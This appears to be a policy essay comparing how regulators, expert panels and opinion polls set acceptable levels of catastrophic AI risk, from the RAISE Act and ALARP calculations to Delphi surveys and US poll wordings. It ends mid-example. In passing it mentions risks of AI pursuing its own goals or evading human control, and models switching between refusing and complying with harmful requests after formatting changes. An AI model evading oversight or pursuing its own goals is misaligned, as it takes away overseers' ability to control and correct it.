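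As a bill, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On an ordinary reading, that would leave out most of the disasters people worry about, since a 1% chance of killing thousands of people is foreseeable and arguably material, but not probable.

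Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law. Large developers must publish frameworks explaining how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act does not require third-party audits. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

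The most important difference for the future may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office will have the power to make rules. It might use that power to define an adequate threshold, but the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

### Industries with numerical limits

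Regulators in older industries often state how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This principle comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety, usually considers a risk ALARP if the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

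American aviation has a single target for the worst failures, those that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. Their probability should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and exactly met that target would have one such failure every 20 years on average. Some members of the public want the same level of safety from AI.

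| Rule | Harm | Limit on probability | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, with no minimum size | None | The developer, subject to the Commission's powers |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | The developer |
| UK nuclear industry | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, with further reduction required down to 1 in a million | The regulator |
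| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | The regulator |

These numbers still depend on value judgements. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways regulators choose them. Some look at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, which is a form of revealed preference. But drivers choose their risk and benefit from the journey, while someone who never uses AI could still die in a pandemic it helped cause. Most regulators seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. A few weigh costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

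The results vary enormously. One British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter for accidents of the same size. The activities differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap. Because the limits are numerical, anyone can see the gap and ask the two regulators to defend their figures, which isn't possible when two companies both just describe their risk as "acceptable".

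### A worked example of gross disproportion

The ALARP test can be turned into a trade-off rate. In this example, the two limits come from the British rules on dangerous substances, and all the other figures are invented.

A regulator decides that the yearly probability of an AI incident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and acceptable below 1 in a million. A developer estimates that the probability for its new model is 8 in 100,000, which is between these limits. A new safeguard would lower this to 2 in 100,000 for the two years the model will be on sale.

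1. The safeguard removes 6 in 100,000 per year for two years, or 0.00012 in total.
2. Multiplied by 1,000 deaths, this prevents 0.12 expected deaths.
3. If the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $1.2 million.
4. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds five times the benefit, the developer must add the safeguard unless it costs more than $6 million.

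An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the safeguard only if it cost $1.2 million or less. If it cost $4 million, it would fail that test, but the developer would still have to add it under ALARP. At $8 million, neither test would require it. If the model's risk had started above 1 in 10,000, the developer would have had to bring it below that limit whatever the cost.

Suppose the main cost is delay, and each day of delay costs $1 million. The longest delay the regulator could require is

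D = f × V × N × Δp / c

where f is the disproportion factor, V is the value of preventing a death, N is the number of deaths, Δp is the reduction in probability and c is the cost of a day's delay. Here D = 5 × 10 × 1,000 × 0.00012 / 1 = 6 days, with money in millions of dollars. Six days for 0.012 percentage points is 500 days per percentage point, or about 16 months. With a factor of one, the rate would be 100 days per point.

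So a regulator that fixes f, V and c has stated how much delay it accepts for a given reduction in risk. The phrase "grossly disproportionate" doesn't specify f. The required delay would be 2.4 days if f were 2, and 12 days if f were 10. An error in the risk estimate could change the delay more. If the safeguard removed ten times as much risk as the developer thought, the required delay would be 60 days, and if it removed a tenth as much, about 14 hours.

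The regulator must also decide whose costs to count. The $1 million a day might include only the developer's lost profit. If patients and businesses would also lose from waiting, c is higher and the required delay is shorter. The rate rises in proportion to the number of deaths. For an incident that kills 100,000 people, it would be about 137 years per percentage point, so even a tiny reduction in risk would justify a long delay.

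### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company may release a model. They propose that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A risk model links the two by tracing how a capability could lead to harm.

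In a simplified, invented example, a regulator allows AI to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Intelligence services think five groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. Without safeguards, the model could add at most 1 in 50,000 to each group's chance of success, because 5 × 1/50,000 = 1/10,000. If filters stop nine attempts in ten, that limit rises to 1 in 5,000. The company would then look for test results that suggest a model gives that much help, and use them as its capability threshold.

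Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies were increasingly building risk models, but seemed to use them mostly to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so. This can make their capability thresholds too strict. Capability thresholds set without using risk thresholds can also be inconsistent, leading a company to spend heavily on a small cyber risk and too little on a larger biological one. Measuring both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would show the difference.

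The regulator must also decide what the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months could miss a weapon that takes three years to build. A limit on added risk needs a baseline. If companies may include their competitors' expected models in that baseline, each can justify behaving recklessly by arguing that the others will do the same. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the same weakness.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform these decisions but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given its risk estimates, if the ability is very beneficial or the estimates seem unreliable. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it also makes it easy for companies to justify lax thresholds unless they have to explain such exceptions to somebody else. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate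 actors to set risk thresholds. Researchers have also asked experts about this.

### A public failure rate with statistical tests

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a numerical standard for deciding whether developers may deploy an AI system. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work, ε. Levy and Perl compare this value judgement to setting a speed limit. Testers would then check whether the system meets the standard, without needing access to its inner workings.

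The testers make many small random changes to an input, such as adding glare to a photograph of a pedestrian. For each altered input, they record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the testers can estimate how often the system would fail. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if this upper estimate is no higher than δ.

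Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. Their example is a proof of concept, and they have not certified a real system. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about ln(1/α) / (2t²) sampled inputs for a margin of t with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a thousand takes 2.3 million inputs. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10^18, even before converting the hourly failure rate into a rate per input. Other statistical bounds could need far fewer inputs, but certifying a system to such a low failure rate would still require an enormous number of tests.

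For language models, scores under simulated typing errors often do not follow a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee fails. The estimates can still be close, and in one comparison they were within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. An error of that size is acceptable for a target of one in a hundred but far too large for a target of one in a billion.

The method also measures only accidental failures. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, but many of the catastrophes that California's law covers start with someone trying to misuse a model. A certificate could therefore be valuable for a braking system but of little use in judging whether a general-purpose model would help a terrorist.

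Levy and Perl distinguish measuring how often an AI system fails from deciding what failure rate is acceptable. This distinction is useful even where the tests are not. Engineers can make the measurement but not the decision, which Levy and Perl argue requires public deliberation. They also argue that no major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

### Are vague standards better?

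The best argument for vague standards is that AI risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts don't have a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Koessler and colleagues add that developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A strict numerical limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates. If expert estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 by consulting only experts who gave low estimates. Under a vague standard, a regulator can look at the whole range and ask for a larger safety margin.

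Vague standards can also adapt. Signatories to the EU Code must keep their frameworks up to date with the state of the art and reassess them at least once a year after releasing a model. But the need to adapt is a better argument against fixed lists of safeguards than against limits on risk. A filter that works in 2026 may be useless in 2028, while a limit on the probability of 1,000 deaths could stay the same because developers can choose how to meet it.

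The case against vague standards is that they usually leave the regulated company to make the first and most important decision about how much risk is acceptable. The company gets the profits from an early release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so even a sincere company may choose differently than the public would. A regulator that wants to object must show that the company's criteria are inadequate without having stated what would be adequate.

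Capability thresholds also have measurement problems. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor formatting changes. A company that relies on such tests could easily misjudge which tier its model is in.

I think risk estimates are too poor to be used to decide releases automatically, but that is a weak reason not to publish a number. A regulator could state the highest risk it is willing to accept, keep using capability thresholds to make decisions, and require companies to explain any conflict between the two. The EU Code already allows companies to express a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. If the Commission required that format, it could compare how much risk companies accept, even if it did not yet trust the estimates enough to reject a model based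 on them.

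## What expert panels agree on: thresholds and risk rankings

Regulators who want to publish a limit on AI risk could ask experts to propose one. Researchers have collected expert views on related questions in two large studies, one on how thresholds should work and the other on how dangerous 24 AI risks are. The experts agreed on a good deal, but nobody asked them how much time or capability they would give up to make AI safer.

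### The survey on thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to a survey on thresholds for advanced AI. The researchers came from GovAI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the OECD's AI policy unit. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers. The 166 participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them.

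The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a mean of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to governments doing so alone (−0.42). They preferred a panel that includes companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08).

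Support was weaker for expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62). On that statement, 32.2% of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any of the 98 statements.

Agreement also tended to fall as the required action became more demanding. Experts strongly agreed that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before release (1.49). They agreed less that a company should pause if its model exceeds a capability threshold and it can't put adequate safeguards in place (0.83). The statement that risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule against releasing any model above a risk threshold had a mean of exactly 0.00. But support for pausing was much higher when a model crosses a red line (1.27). Experts seem willing to accept a demanding response when the danger is clear enough, but the survey can't show how clear it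 has to be, or how long a pause they had in mind.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that almost 97% of experts in an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breaches a threshold for intolerable risk. But multiple experts doubted that companies would halt, because of competition.

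### Why experts can agree on "justified" but not on a threshold

Experts agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42). Schuett and colleagues defined a justified threshold as one based on explicit arguments for why systems above it would pose severe risks. This definition covers only risks, so a threshold could meet it while blocking a model that would save far more lives than it endangered.

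The experts then rated four ways of choosing a risk threshold. The table gives their mean agreement with each, along with an invented example. In every example, a regulator chooses the highest acceptable annual chance that AI kills an average citizen.

| Basis for the threshold | Mean agreement | Invented reasoning | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 | The median expert on a panel would accept this risk | 1 in 100,000 |
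| Other industries | 0.61 | The regulator copies a strict limit for chemical plants | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 | AI is worth $500 a year to each person, and preventing a death is worth $10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Revealed preferences | −0.02 | People accept this risk when they drive | 1 in 10,000 |

The strictest limit is 100 times lower than the loosest, although a regulator could defend any of them with an explicit argument. Only the cost-benefit analysis uses a stated trade-off rate, $10 million per death prevented. A regulator who copies a limit from chemical plants also adopts the trade-off between safety and cost behind that limit, usually without noticing.

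The OECD's (2025) summary of an expert meeting on the preliminary results records a distinction between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it to accept, which Levy and Perl also draw. This helps explain the disagreement, because the statement that thresholds should be justified does not separate the two. Someone who wants better risk estimates and someone who wants a public debate about values can both agree with the statement, but neither would consider the other's kind of justification sufficient.

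Schuett and colleagues found no consensus on how to justify specific thresholds, but the experts do not appear to have divided into opposing groups. The five most divisive statements had standard deviations between 0.90 and 0.97, and none of them concerned how to justify a threshold. If half the experts had somewhat agreed with cost-benefit analysis and the other half had somewhat disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 1. More likely, many of them mildly supported several methods at once, which they could do because they never had to pick one.

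The low score for revealed preferences applies only to basing thresholds on the risks people take in everyday activities. Experts may have been lukewarm about this because those risks are voluntary. They were not asked about basing thresholds on what the public says it would accept. They did support public input into thresholds (0.66), though less than input from academics (1.43) or AI companies (1.12).

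The experts came closest to endorsing a trade-off when they supported the ALARP principle (0.90). But they did not say how large a sacrifice counts as grossly disproportionate, and in the earlier worked example that choice changed the required delay fivefold.

### Does the format invite agreement?

People may agree with a reasonable-sounding statement because agreeing is easier than finding fault with it, and respondents to this survey gave up nothing by agreeing. More than 40 of the 98 statements had a mean above 1, while only five had a mean of −0.42 or lower. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never explicitly asked whether thresholds were appropriate, so the survey may have implied that they were. Four participants thought the format was unsuitable for capturing diverse views.

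The experts didn't agree with everything they were shown, and they rejected the proposal for a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), among other statements. They could also explain their answers in writing. In a separate public consultation, 45 people answered open-ended questions, and many raised the same worries about measuring risk. A general tendency to agree would also raise most scores by a similar amount, so it matters less for comparing statements than for judging whether 0.6 shows real support.

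A future survey could measure the tendency directly. Half the experts, chosen at random, would rate "risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis", and the other half would rate "risk thresholds should not be based on cost-benefit analysis". If the true level of support is m and the tendency to agree adds b to every score, the two means are

A = m + b and B = −m + b

so m = (A − B)/2 and b = (A + B)/2. If A were 0.59 and B were −0.19, true support would be 0.39, and the tendency to agree would account for the other 0.20. This assumes that people are equally inclined to agree with both versions, which may not be quite true, since negative statements are harder to read.

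Experts' jobs may also affect their answers. People in the private sector agreed much less strongly than others that a company should notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). They were also neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while others supported it (−0.08 against 0.70). They may know more about how hard these rules would be to follow, or they may be protecting their employers. This group probably contained only about 25 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a panel's average depends partly on how many industry experts it includes.

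### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A Delphi study is a survey of experts in several rounds, in which each sees the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries. It had three rounds:

1. In September 2025, experts gave their ratings and could explain their reasons.
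2. In October, they saw how the group had answered, read other experts' reasons without names attached, and could change their ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with the results of the second round.

The 24 risks included discrimination, fraud, weapons, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated environmental harm, while 163 had relevant knowledge of AI's lack of transparency.

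To rate a risk's severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome was catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. An expert who expected moderate harm but feared a small chance of disaster could report both, which a single score would not allow.

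Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for four of the risks experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
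|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

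These figures show how much risk some effort would remove but not what that effort would sacrifice, so they give at most half of a trade-off rate. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. If an expert imagined a six-month slowdown that cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by ten points, each point would take 0.6 months of delay, but if she imagined a three-year slowdown, each point would take 3.6 months. Even if the length of the slowdown were known, it would show only how much delay the reduction requires, not how much she would accept, which might be ten times as much or none at all.

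Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work or how easy each risk is to reduce, so their ranking reflects perceived danger, not a comparison of costs and benefits. A regulator that funded work on the risks in order of severity could therefore spend its whole budget on a problem nobody can fix and neglect a smaller one that a cheap filter would solve.

Adding the probabilities together also wouldn't show how much total risk a slowdown might remove, because the 18 risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could cause it. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a combined probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% only if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing one.

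### Where the experts still disagreed

Besides severity, the experts rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap may come from the scale's upper limit, because experts who think a group is extremely vulnerable and those who think it is even more vulnerable must both answer 5, which hides their disagreement.

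Experts broadly agreed that the public and AI users are most exposed to harm, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments bear most of the responsibility for preventing it. Better evidence could settle the remaining disputes about vulnerability, which are largely factual, but disputes about responsibility are largely about values, such as how far to blame a company that only supplies computing power. When rating severity, experts differed most over how likely catastrophic outcomes are, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues its own goals. A vote on slowing AI development could easily depend on how likely people think such a risk is.

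Experts also agreed much less when asked to name the three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. This difference may partly reflect who answered, since all the experts could choose from all 24 risks, but only those with relevant knowledge had rated each risk's severity.

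### Convergence or conformity

If experts' answers converge over three rounds, the experts may have learned from each other or followed the majority. Saeri and colleagues argue that the Delphi method reduces conformity because answers are anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. Experts also see each other's reasons, which can clear up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions.

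Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to high-status colleagues, but experts can still feel pressure to agree with the majority. An expert who rated a risk at 2 and then saw most of the group at 4 might move to 3 without reading any arguments. That could be sensible, since disagreement from many informed people is some evidence that she is wrong. But a regulator who treated the 272 final answers as independent opinions would be counting some of the same evidence several times.

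The article's main results compare the two scenarios, not the three rounds, so they don't show how much experts changed their answers from one round to the next. The data are public, so other researchers could check, but they would also need to look at which experts left, because 58 of the 272 did not complete all three rounds. Suppose 85 of 100 experts are within a point of the median and ten of the other 15 drop out. Without anyone changing their mind, the share within a point rises from 85% to 94%, which is enough to meet that part of the consensus rule.

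A better test would show half the experts only the group's ratings and the other half only its written reasons. If the ratings-only half converged as much as the other half, learning from arguments would probably explain little of the convergence.

### What AI researchers say should come first

Broader surveys of AI researchers address priorities more directly. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 77% of 475 respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is evidence that most did not regard AGI as a goal to pursue for its own sake. But the comparison is lopsided, because hardly anyone would defend an unacceptable balance. The 77% could include both researchers who would accept a 5% chance of disaster to get AGI soon and researchers who would accept only a one-in-a-million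 chance.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors from leading AI conferences, asks how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does now. In its 2023 survey, most respondents wanted it to have more priority. The question at least has a direction and a reference point, but "more" covers both a researcher who would raise safety's share of research spending from 2% to 3% and one who would raise it to 30%. It also leaves open whether the money would come from capability research, other sciences or taxpayers. A respondent's answer can also change while their preference stays the same, since someone who thinks the right share is 5% would ask for more when the actual share is 2% and for less when it is 8%.

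All these results also depend on who replies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, a panel of safety specialists will probably give more alarming answers than a random sample of machine learning researchers.

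The Delphi study is especially vulnerable to this problem. Some of its experts nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be unusually concerned, but reply that telling 24 technical risks apart requires specialists. That is a good defence of the ranking, since a panel that overestimated every risk by the same proportion would still put them in the right order. The argument supports the probabilities less well, and a regulator would need those to decide how long a delay is justified.

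The thresholds survey had a higher response rate, at 43.8%. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a 2023 forerunner that used the same kind of agreement scale, received responses from 51 of 92 invited experts. If 80% of the thresholds survey's respondents agreed with a statement, the share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 35% to 91%, depending on what the non-respondents thought. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a short follow-up with a random sample of non-respondents would narrow the range considerably.

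## Opinion polls that set safety against speed

Pollsters can reach a much broader group than the expert panels did, but they usually have only a sentence or two to describe the trade-off. American polls about AI mostly use three types of question. In an importance rating, people say how much each goal matters. On a pace scale, they say how fast development should go. In a forced choice, they pick one of two positions, each stated with its downside.

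*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a scale for rating the pace of AI and a question that states a drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a forced-choice question asked by Gallup.

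| Form | Sample and date | What the pollster asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | AP-NORC: 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI | About 80% rated human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about 50% innovation |
| Scale of pace | Quinnipiac: US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of AI development comes closest to their view | 30% stop "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
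| Support or oppose, with a cost | The same Quinnipiac poll | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Forced choice | Gallup: US adults, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |

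### Rating several goals at once

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that AP-NORC's respondents rated protecting workers about as highly as human control. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, and slightly less than half gave a high rating to competing with China.

People could rate every goal highly because rating one highly didn't require rating another lower. If 80% rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 80 + 50 − 100 = 30% must have done both. Their answers don't show what they would do if the two goals conflicted. The 30-point gap between the two percentages suggests that human control has wider support, but it doesn't show how much innovation anyone would give up for it.

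Ratings are better for finding out which goals belong in the discussion. Respondents rated workers' jobs as highly as human control, although company policies and laws on frontier AI are mostly about catastrophes. A pollster who asks only about safety and speed could miss much of what people want from a slowdown.

### Too fast, slow down or stop

In the same AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure for "too quickly", 63%, from a survey in February. But only 19% in Pew's survey said the pace was about right and 2% too slow, while 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. Opinions may have changed in the seven months between the polls, but part of the difference probably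 comes from how easily people could decline to take a side.

"Too fast" is as vague as "slower", since it covers both people who want a short delay and people who want a permanent stop. Quinnipiac's scale separates them better: 30% would stop, 47% would slow down, 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would go faster, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

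Support for stopping depends heavily on what else people can choose. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, about twice Quinnipiac's 30%. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total far more than 100%, so many people must have supported both. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between stopping and slowing down, and most of those who wanted either chose to slow down.

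Support for stopping AI also depends on the kind of stop a poll describes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose "stop", but that stop would end once someone could evaluate the systems. A person who wants a six-month halt could therefore choose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll and reject it in YouGov's.

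Most of CBS's respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both would be possible if China slowed down too, or if the American lead were large enough to give some of it up. Otherwise, respondents would have to give up one of these wishes, and a question about pace doesn't show which. Some may support a slowdown only if rivals join it, as several AI companies do.

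### Adding a cost to the question

A forced choice is an improvement because it makes clear to people that they may have to give something up. In Gallup's poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% chose safety rules even when told that development might be slower. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers.

The wording of a question affects how attractive each side looks. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that adequate rules already exist and that choosing speed means removing them. Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind, so someone who wanted to keep privacy protections but opposed any delay for safety testing could have chosen the rules.

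The 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes. According to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% preferred to get it right and 23% preferred speed. Speed got much more support than the 9% it received in Gallup's poll, which is surprising because the Harris question linked speed to mistakes. One likely reason is that the two Harris shares add up to 100%, while 11% of Gallup's respondents said they were unsure. Even if all of those 11% had chosen speed, its share would have been only 20%, so the rest of the gap must come from the wording, the sample or the date.

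### Eight wordings and one direction

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit, tested the effect of wording more thoroughly by asking about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) covers 1,007 likely voters who answered online on 10 and 11 June. The table follows the numbering in *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), which gives the full wording.

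| Question | Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Government tests models for national security risks | Oppose | 59% | 23% |
| 12 | Formal safety review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| 13 | Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| 14 | More focus on safety review | More focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| 15 | Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
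| 16 | Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| 26 | Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| 31 | Safety tests that companies must run before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |

Supporters of oversight outnumber opponents by at least five to two every time, but the size of the majority is much less certain. A campaigner could report that nearly four in five voters want mandatory safety standards, while an opponent could use answers from the same people on the same two days to report that four in ten do not support government safety testing.

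Some of the 19-point range reflects real differences between the policies, not just wording. Question 11 has government experts test the models, and question 31 has companies do it. A voter who distrusts the government could sensibly support only testing by companies.

The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but Question 26, which had the largest majority, mentions no drawback. It describes guardrails that would prevent AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Four of the other questions (11, 12, 15 and 31) include a warning that oversight could slow innovation or AI development. Support averages about 66% on those four and 68.5% on the four without that warning. The questions differ in other ways, but mentioning an unspecified slowdown does not seem to reduce support much.

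The poll's source is also a reason for some caution. The AI Policy Institute favours a more measured pace of AI development, and its *New Polling* (2026) presents the institute's surveys as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act". The institute also used an opt-in panel of people who sign up to take surveys, whereas AP-NORC uses a probability panel, whose members researchers select at random and then invite.

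The institute weighted its results to match the voting population by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. These adjustments can't correct for differences the institute didn't measure. For example, people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than other voters of the same age and education. The reported margin of error of 4.2 percentage points doesn't include error from such differences.

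In the institute's defence, it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and reports that the results were similar. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that an earlier YouGov poll for the institute found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, Quinnipiac, which has no such stake, found 77% in favour of slowing or stopping AI and 5% in favour of going faster. The institute also published the full wording of its questions.

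Support for the testing bill in question 31 varied by age. Voters aged 65 and over supported it 83% to 4%, but those under 35 supported it by only 46% to 32%.

### Why support for a ban depends on the alternative

Three of the institute's questions compare the same three policies in pairs: mandatory safety standards, no regulation, and a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves that such systems would be safe.

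| Pairing | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% for standards | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for a ban | 19% |

Taken alone, the last row could support the headline "Most voters want to ban more powerful AI", and the row above it could support "Most voters reject a ban". Neither headline would be false, but each would leave out the alternative.

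The figures are consistent with many people ranking standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. At least 44% chose standards in both of the first two pairings, because 78 + 66 − 100 = 44. At least 29% chose the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban, because 63% chose the ban in the last pairing and only 34% did not choose standards in the second. These figures support the institute's conclusion that people choose the ban mostly because they reject having no rules.

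The institute then asked a parallel set of questions about local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, voters preferred to ban new data centres from their community by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had guardrails, support for the ban, which was described identically, fell to 38%, and 47% chose the data centre. When asked to choose between the two kinds of data centre, voters preferred the one with guardrails by 73% to 6%.

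A 19-point drop can occur without anyone changing their mind between questions. The following invented group of 100 voters produces it with fixed rankings.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Ban | Guardrails | No rules |
| 19 | Guardrails | Ban | No rules |
| 37 | Guardrails | No rules | Ban |
| 6 | No rules | Guardrails | Ban |

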